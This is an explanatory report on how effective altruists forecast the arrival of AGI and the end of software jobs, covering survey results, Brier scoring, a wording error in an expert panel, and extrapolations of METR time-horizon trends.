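# Effective altruists' forecasts of imminent AGI and vanishing software jobs, and what they do to trust in the movement

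## What are effective altruists forecasting, and when is a forecast overconfident?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, then donate or choose careers accordingly. The term also covers the charities, funders and online forums around the movement. Many members expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years. AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some members also expect AI to end software engineering as a job. These forecasts already influence careers and donations, so it matters whether they are sound and whether outsiders will keep trusting the movement if the forecasts prove wrong.

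### From charity evaluation to AGI

The movement formed in the late 2000s from several groups with separate origins. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar. Two years later the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped found Giving What We Can at Oxford. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, started in 2011. Late that year the Oxford groups needed a legal name for an umbrella charity and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" by vote, not expecting the public to take up the phrase.

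Effective altruists have been interested in AI since the movement began. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied the dangers of advanced technology before the movement had a name, and many people who shared that interest met on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. LessWrong and the movement's own EA Forum still have many writers and readers in common, though a good share of LessWrong's users do not consider themselves effective altruists. The movement's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), grew out of GiveWell and mostly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

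The movement also overlaps with the staff of AI companies, especially Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

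80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it went further and said it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well and do "little to no" research into careers unrelated to AI. It called the change a bet that might not pay off.

MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that some people saw EA as a "legacy movement" that had done its job by spotting AI early, and that others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed instead that the wider movement take on the whole transition to a post-AGI society, including questions that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone, such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, mass persuasion and the governance of space. He suggested that about half of the movement's online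 public debate should concern this transition, while work on poverty and animals continued. He also saw a "reasonable chance" that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years. In that case, he thought, the yearly chance of its arrival would fall a good deal, because investment could not keep growing at its recent pace. He described his own focus as a plan for the next five years.

### Claims that sound alike

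Much of the disagreement over these forecasts comes from treating claims of different strength as if they were the same. Someone who thinks AGI is *at least 10% likely by 2030* may expect 2030 to pass without it but still change careers because of it, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. *More likely than not by 2030* means a probability above 50%. *Coming by 2030* gives no probability, and most listeners will take it as near certainty. If 2030 ends without AGI, the 10% forecast will still look reasonable, a 55% forecast will have been slightly on the wrong side of 50%, and the flat prediction will have been false.

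80,000 Hours' wording shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. In its announcement on the EA Forum, it called AGI by 2030 "plausible" but "far from guaranteed". Some time after January 2026 it changed "by 2030" on its website to "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it now puts more probability on 2030–2035 than on the years before 2030, but less than half on each. So 80,000 Hours doesn't think AGI is more likely than not by 2030. The footnote leaves open whether it thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2035. The probabilities could be 20% before 2030 and 25% for 2030–2035, which total less than half, or 30% and 45%, which total more. A reader who knew only that a careers charity had reorganised itself around AGI could easily have assumed it was far more confident.

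In an AGI forecast, the definition matters as much as the date. By "full" AGI MacAskill means a model that does almost any cognitive task as well as an expert, at lower cost, and learns from as few examples as an expert needs. But he also calls GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the first "very weak AGI". By that looser definition AGI arrived years ago, so a forecaster who never says which definition they mean can claim to be right whatever happens.

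Forecasters also need to distinguish three claims about software. *Automating tasks* means AI does particular pieces of a programmer's work, such as writing a function or finding a bug. *Automating the whole of coding* means AI can turn any specification into working software without a human programmer. *Ending the occupation* means employers stop hiring software engineers, which also depends on who decides what to build, who answers for failures, and how much more software customers buy once it gets cheaper. Suppose writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI takes over all of it. If engineers spend the freed time on the rest of the job, each can deliver about 1.67 times as much, and employment holds steady if demand for software grows by two thirds. Evidence that AI writes most code therefore bears directly on the first claim, partly on the second, and only loosely on the third.

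### Credences, medians and most likely years

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A forecast of when AGI will arrive (a "timeline") is a set of credences, one for each possible date. People usually reduce it to a single year, commonly the median or the mode, which can be quite different. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, and the mode is the single most likely date.

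At the end of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. The middle column below shows one way to spread those probabilities over the years.

| AGI arrives in | Credence at the end of 2026 | Credence at the end of 2027, if AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | – |
| 2028 | 12% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% |
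| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| 2031 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 2032 | 5% | 6.25% |
| Later or never | 39% | 48.75% |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, and the median is the end of 2030. A newspaper could truthfully report "AGI most likely in 2027" even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without AGI.

Now suppose that it does pass. The 20 points on 2027 are gone, and the forecaster has to scale up the remaining 80 so that they again add to 100. Of those 80, 30 lay on the years 2028 to 2030, so the credence in AGI by the end of 2030 becomes

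(0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%.

After a year without AGI, the median slips to 2032 and the most likely year becomes 2028. Another such year would push the most likely year to 2029. To an outsider, the forecaster seems to be always promising AGI next year, and sometimes that is true. Readers can tell by checking whether the forecaster published the full probability distribution beforehand. If so, the later dates follow arithmetically from that distribution.

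The forecaster needs other evidence to keep saying 50% by 2030, though a fairly modest amount is enough. Moving from 37.5% back to 50% takes evidence about 1.7 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2028–2030 as if it doesn't. A year of unexpectedly fast progress might supply that, but stagnation should push the figure below 37.5%.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts given as percentages. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated probability across all forecasts, so a lower score is better.

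| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

When an event doesn't happen, a 95% forecast gets a penalty of 0.90 and a 60% forecast gets 0.36. Higher confidence improves the score slightly if the event happens and worsens it much more if it doesn't. Over many similar events, forecasting 95% scores better than forecasting 60% only if the events happen more than 77.5% of the time. Because the error is squared, a person who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by stating 70%, rather than a higher or lower number.

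The table shows that sceptics can be overconfident too. If a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date and it does arrive, the sceptic's penalty is 0.98, which is larger than the penalty for an enthusiast who said 95% and was wrong. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than one's accuracy justifies, whether they are close to 0% or to 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports a mean score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people with a proven record on mostly short-range questions, and 0.103 for the best AI models in the comparison. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

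Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. About one in twenty of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 95% will fail to happen, so a single miss cannot prove overconfidence. It is still evidence, and its strength depends on the stated probability. If an overconfident forecaster's "95%" events happen only 70% of the time, that forecaster misses six times as often as a calibrated one. An observer who began with a 10% suspicion of overconfidence should then raise it to 40% after one miss. A failed 60% forecast is much weaker evidence. If the overconfident forecaster's "60%" events happen half the time, the same suspicion rises from 10% to only about 12%.

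It is hard to check AGI forecasts for overconfidence because AGI arrives once or not at all. Counting many forecasters doesn't help much, since a thousand people who read the same forums and accept the same argument will be right or wrong together, and their joint failure is closer to one miss than to a thousand. A more practical check is to score forecasts about things that happen on the way to AGI, such as test results, company revenues or programmers' employment, where dozens of questions can be settled within a year or two. Even those scores are rough, because a fairly large forecasting competition has around 50 questions, and Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* puts the sampling error at that size at well over 10%.

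### Trust in what?

If a prominent effective altruist's confident forecast fails, people might lose trust in the forecaster's accuracy. The arithmetic above indicates roughly how much trust they should lose.

Trusting a forecaster's honesty is different from trusting the forecast, since sincere people are often wrong. Trust in their honesty depends on whether their public number matches their private one, whether they admit to revisions, and who gains if others believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours left a note saying it had changed its wording when it could have edited silently. Anthropic's staff own shares that rise in value if investors expect powerful AI soon, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But Transformer relayed reports that would-be buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell, and people who keep their shares probably believe what they say about the technology. Caution for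 the sake of appearances also threatens honesty, as when a forecaster privately believes 60% but publicly says 20% to avoid ridicule. MacAskill complained that after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of a major EA donor, leading figures fell into a "PR mentality" and asked what was good for the brand before asking what was true.

A failed AI forecast could also reduce trust in the movement's other work. The case for malaria nets does not depend on when AGI arrives, so a failed forecast is weak evidence against it. At most, it might suggest that the same habits of reasoning go wrong elsewhere. But donors and newcomers may not separate the two so clearly, particularly when the same organisations and people support both. The turn to AI can also damage this trust even if no forecast fails. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement feared that people drawn to other causes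 would lose one of the movement's "most trusted entry points", and asked the organisation to launch its AGI work under a different name.

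## How soon do effective altruists expect AGI, and how do they differ from other forecasters?

In the most recent polls, taken on the EA Forum in late 2025 and among AI safety leaders in February 2026, the typical respondent thought AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by the early or mid-2030s. A broad panel of AI experts gives dates at least fifteen years later, though some of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI.

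### Members and leaders

In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a Forum user asked readers by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. Voters gave their median year by choosing one of 21 positions on a scale that ran from 2026 to 2300 and ended with "later" and "never". The middle vote was 2035. The scale had no position for 2033 or 2034, and the pollster estimated that the median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale. About 15% of voters chose 2030 or earlier.

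Forum users chose whether to vote, and the pollster suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and expected AGI sooner. If so, the movement as a whole expects AGI later than the poll suggests. The format also deterred some sceptics. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 well below 1 in 10,000 but could not name a median year. He or she tried a random number generator, got 2158 and then 2083, and saw no reason to prefer either.

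The leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on risks of human extinction and similar catastrophes. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. About 22% of the leaders gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035.

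Forty-eight leaders also named the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and their median was 2030. So the typical leader in this survey thinks there is about a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive by then.

The leaders' definition is harder to meet than the Forum's because it includes manual jobs such as construction and hairdressing. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The leaders' median was still earlier than that of the Forum's voters, so the gap between leaders and ordinary members would probably be larger than two years if both groups had used the same definition.

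The leaders were also a more selected group, because the organisers chose whom to invite and someone who expects AGI in 2090 has little reason to build a career around its dangers. One critic of the survey guessed that the circle it drew on represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that this kind of skew was fair for a meeting about existential risk. That is reasonable, but it means the survey can't show what well-informed people in general believe.

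### How the dates moved closer

Five years earlier, the movement's best-known estimates were much more cautious. Davidson (2021) put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8% in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. He asked what someone should expect who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since a conference at Dartmouth in 1956 and had not yet succeeded. Each year of research counts as a trial with some chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate for the next one. In the simplest version of the rule, if the chance in the first year was 1 in *m* and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

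*k* / (*m* − 1 + *n* + *k*).

The calculation counts 64 years without AGI up to 2020 and 16 more years until 2036. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Forum post that introduced the work, Davidson favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Those values put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/179, or about 9%, and 16/1,079, or about 1.5%. He also tried counting trials in researcher-years and in computing power. As these inputs grow, each calendar year contains more trials, which raises the estimate.

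The 8% was therefore a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at progress in AI. In 2020 Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had looked at that progress, compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates based on the human brain. She estimated a 15% chance of "transformative" AI, roughly AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that these figures had been close to her overall view. Holden Karnofsky gave similar estimates of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

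In April 2022, just after Google published results from PaLM, a large language model, and from robots that used language models to plan their actions, a LessWrong user argued that such dates were too late. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gave a probability of more than 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. The writer wanted the movement's leaders to switch to mass advocacy among AI researchers to push for limits on computing power. The writer also assured readers that they would lose no credibility if nothing dramatic had happened after three years, since the big changes would be obvious by then.

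Many commenters objected. One strongly disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and called Karnofsky's figures more reasonable. Another replied that crying wolf "is always a thing" and that the post named no event that anyone could use to check it. Others feared that an alarm without a plan would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed rules. Within days the writer retracted the call to action as "rash and ill-conceived", apologised, and told readers to adjust their opinion of the writer accordingly, but the retraction note did not change the probability.

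Three years later a commenter under the same post argued that it had been right and its critics wrong, and that the movement would be better off if it had started campaigning in 2022. The commenter mistakenly wrote that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction; it came out about seven months after. The forecast also can't be settled yet, because its seven years run until April 2029 and the post never defined "extremely dangerous". But the critics' confidence in slow progress now looks misplaced, and a movement that listened only to them would have been poorly prepared.

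Cotra noted in her update that year that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and among some machine learning researchers. A month later, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) reviewed MacAskill's book in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, arguing that MacAskill underestimated the risk of AI taking over and overestimated the risk of technological stagnation.

By 2025 James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher who had criticised effective altruists' AI forecasts since 2018, thought the movement's mainstream view was that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He mainly criticised an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse about AI speeding up research. One of the two replied that they had not argued for AGI by 2030. He too thought AGI was unlikely by then, if it meant that humans no longer outperformed AI at essentially any cognitive skill.

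Fodor was right that the forecast dates had come much closer, and 80,000 Hours had just reorganised itself around the possibility of AGI by 2030. But the typical Forum voter later that year did not think AGI *probable* by 2030, and neither did the typical leader in February 2026. Expected dates may have moved slightly later between the vote and February 2026. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for AGI moved later by two years between February 2025 and February 2026.

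Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for over two decades, makes the opposite complaint. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he claims that Open Philanthropy acted on a median AGI forecast more than 30 years away and a chance of AI ruin below 10%, whatever individual employees believed. He invited people who knew the organisation to prove him wrong. Cotra's median in 2020 was 30 years away, so his claim about dates has some basis. One respondent thought that if forecasts of AGI by 2027 turn out to be much too early, she also deserves credit for resisting them.

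### What forecasters outside the movement expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

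Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median estimate of when this would happen, if it did, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, gives it a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional chances are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. Similarly, their conditional 25% by 2039 becomes 20% overall. These figures are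 approximate because they combine medians from different people. The typical effective altruist leader at the summit gives AGI even odds by 2033, whereas the typical LEAP expert gives it about a 20% chance by 2039.

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published researchers. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 or 2116* summarises the results. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the Metaculus forecast at a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

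| Group | Asked | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of 2025 jobs, including manual ones | 2033 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | A system meets four criteria, including robotics | 2033 |
| EA Forum voters | Late 2025 | AI can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2035 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
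| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI can do every *task* | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI can do every *occupation* | 2116 |

The researchers' answers about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and could not fully explain it. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would adopt the technology, though the question was about what was feasible. The occupation question also came after a list of specific jobs, and thinking about real jobs one at a time may make full automation seem further off. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Quoting only one of these dates can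 make researchers' forecasts look either fairly close to those of effective altruists or nearly a century later.

Smaller differences in wording matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute's own post set the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in the main text but at top human performance in a footnote. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, and too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

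But definitions cannot explain the whole gap. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than the summit's, yet the experts' date is 17 years later. Waiting for most of a panel to agree that AGI exists might add a few years. The rest looks like real disagreement, mostly about what happens after the next few years. The median LEAP expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Many of these forecasters expect it to take a long time to get from a capable software agent to a system that outperforms professionals in every office job.

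Forecasts on Metaculus agree with those of the summit's leaders, but they are not an independent check. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI, and many effective altruists forecast there. The same problem affects Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters who had studied AI closely. In 2023 they gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, close to what the summit's leaders said three years later. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, most of whom lacked expertise in AI, gave it a 1% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance only by 2081.

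The people who have studied AI most therefore tend to give the earliest dates. Either they have learned something that others have missed, or people who already expected AGI soon chose to study it. Surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, but checking past forecasts against what happened can help. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most and that AI experts underestimated it too. That is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than LEAP does. It doesn't establish a date of 2033, because forecasters can underestimate gains in test scores and still be right that AGI is far off.

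### The wording error in the expert panel

LEAP is probably the best outside check on the movement's forecasts, but one of its most quoted results was initially wrong. LEAP's first survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, it is a useful assistant. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

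The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first criticised the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers. Bouchard thought this was far too ambitious for the bottom of the scale and worried that it would pull respondents' answers upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute had also left the words "best matching" out of its summary. A world with much less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best, so choosing it did not mean expecting everything in it.

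Six days later, Bouchard added the most important objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick "slow" would write down 30%, and so would an expert who is 99% sure of it.

An example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert trusts the panel enough to expect 90% of panelists to say progress was rapid if it was, and 10% to say so if it wasn't. On average, the expert should then expect the share who say so to be 10% plus 0.8 times the expert's own probability of rapid progress.

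| Expert's probability of rapid progress | Average share expected to say "rapid" | Single most likely share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 90% |

An expert who answers with the average gives a number fairly close to the probability of rapid progress, though too high when that probability is low. An expert who answers with the most likely share writes 10% whether the probability is 5% or 45%. If every expert had used the average and trusted the panel exactly this much, the reported 23% would mean a probability of about 16%. But nobody knows which number each expert gave or how much they trusted the panel.

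The institute scored answers by their squared error, which rewards giving the average. But titotal, an EA Forum writer who took up Bouchard's objection, doubted that respondents would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered the question, said he had misread it. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, titotal concluded that nobody could be sure which question respondents thought they were answering.

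Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, quickly agreed to restore "best matching" but at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. He argued that people will still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, and that the panel's verdict gives researchers something to score forecasts against. His colleague Ezra Karger added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what their peers are likely to conclude. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that one question out of 18 did not undermine the rest.

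By 2 December 2025, less than three weeks after Bouchard's first post, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement on the EA Forum. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal suggested asking experts in future for their own probability of the scenario, to show readers what they believe, as well as a prediction about the panel, which researchers can score.

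In 2026, respondents to the AGI question gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, which avoided the vote-share problem. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. In titotal's example, someone puts rapid progress at 23% and expects the panel to declare it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should answer 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The dates of 2050 and 2047 are therefore forecasts of what a panel will say, and they could differ by some years from when the same people expect AGI itself.

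### The typical member and the loudest voices

Most of the effective altruists surveyed expect AGI within about a decade, which is earlier than most other groups expect it. But they aren't sure it is imminent, and only about 15% of the Forum's voters and 22% of the summit's leaders thought it at least as likely as not by 2030. Members who never vote in AI polls probably expect it later than those who do.

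Individual members can also be very unsure of their own forecasts. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

Outsiders are more likely to have heard dates much earlier than the typical member's forecast. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave three examples from what they called some of the most prominent voices in AI safety: Anthropic expects AI equal to a "country of geniuses" by early 2027, the essay series *Situational Awareness* predicts AGI by 2027, and the AI safety community's most successful publication is called *AI 2027*. Even these forecasters can be much less certain than a headline date suggests. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, gave an 80% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far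 beyond human ability, would arrive between 2027 and 2195, a 10% chance that it would arrive earlier, and a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never.

Early dates also spread more easily, because AGI next year is a better story than AGI in 2090. In a 2025 comment under *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* on the Forum, a longtime member described the movement as now expecting AGI to bring apocalypse or utopia within three to ten years. Those dates are close to what the summit's leaders say. But someone who knows the movement through *AI 2027* will start judging it in 2027, years before the typical member expects AGI.

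## Do trends in AI point to AGI within a few years?

If current trends continue, AI should be able to do a month's worth of well-specified computer work by late 2027 or 2028. The trends are much weaker evidence about work whose results nobody can check quickly, and AGI would have to do that work too.

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out the argument from trends for readers new to the subject. He argued that four things were making AI better and that all four could continue until about 2028. After that, adding computing power would become much harder. So either AI would be good enough by around 2030 to speed up its own development, or progress would slow considerably. Todd called the two outcomes roughly equally likely, though his own estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

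### Todd's four drivers

In *pretraining*, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text and adjust it until it predicts missing words well. With more computing power, a model can learn from more text and pick up subtler patterns. Todd reported that developers used about four times as much computing power on leading models each year, and that better algorithms made that power about three times as effective. Together, these increase "effective" computing power twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold (12⁵) over five years. A model trained in 2028 could therefore have as large an advantage over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had over GPT-2, which could barely string paragraphs together. The training would cost around $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of a year's profits. Todd thought developers would probably have enough text to train on until then.

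*Reinforcement learning* comes after pretraining. Developers give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it towards the reasoning that led to right answers. On a set of science questions written for people with PhDs, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1, which had this training, got 70% right, about as many as the PhDs. Todd estimated that companies could put about 1,000 times more computing power into this kind of training. They wouldn't run out of examples, because a model's correct solutions can be used to train the next model.

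Models also do better with more *thinking time*. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as its thinking time increased 100-fold. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could think usefully for the equivalent of a minute, and o1 for about an hour. Developers can also train a new model to immediately give answers that an older model needed a long time to reach, then let the new model think for even longer.

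*Agent scaffolding* is software that gives a model tools, a memory, and a cycle of planning, acting and checking. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%, so a modest gain in reliability can make a nearly useless agent useful. Todd thought agents were the least certain of the four drivers, because they might need a more fundamental breakthrough to work well.

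### Why 2030 matters

Todd expected the next tenfold increase after a $10 billion training run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the biggest technology companies earn in a year. He estimated that AI chips would use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could make five times as many by using capacity that goes to mobile phone chips, but making fifty times as many would be extremely hard. Improving algorithms takes more and more researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

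Todd calculated that if growth fell to 50% a year, an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That is about right if computing power and algorithms together improve by 50% a year, but if each improves by 50%, it would take about seven years. Either way, someone who accepts Todd's argument and sees no AGI by the early 2030s should then expect a much longer wait.

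The four drivers are mostly inputs, and increasing the inputs to a technology can bring smaller and smaller gains. So Todd also extrapolated test results, giving most weight to a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

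METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task, although METR has to estimate the length of some tasks that it has no reliable times for. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

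*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% time horizon, and *k* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

If *k* is 0.86, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or 2 hours. METR found roughly this ratio in its early measurements.

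| Length of task for a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

An employer would trust this model with two-hour tasks if they could tolerate one failure in five, but only with tasks of up to three minutes if they could tolerate one in a hundred. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

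The curve also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the line

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in the original paper. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives OpenAI's o3 about 110 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Todd's rough extrapolation gave only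 six hours for the end of 2026.

If a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000, it takes about 2.6 doublings to go from 27 hours to a working month (log₂(167/27)) and about 6.2 to go from 27 hours to a working year.

| If horizons double every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.2 months (from one hour in March 2025 to 27 in November 2026) | October 2027 | January 2029 |
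| 7 months (METR's estimate in March 2025) | June 2028 | July 2030 |

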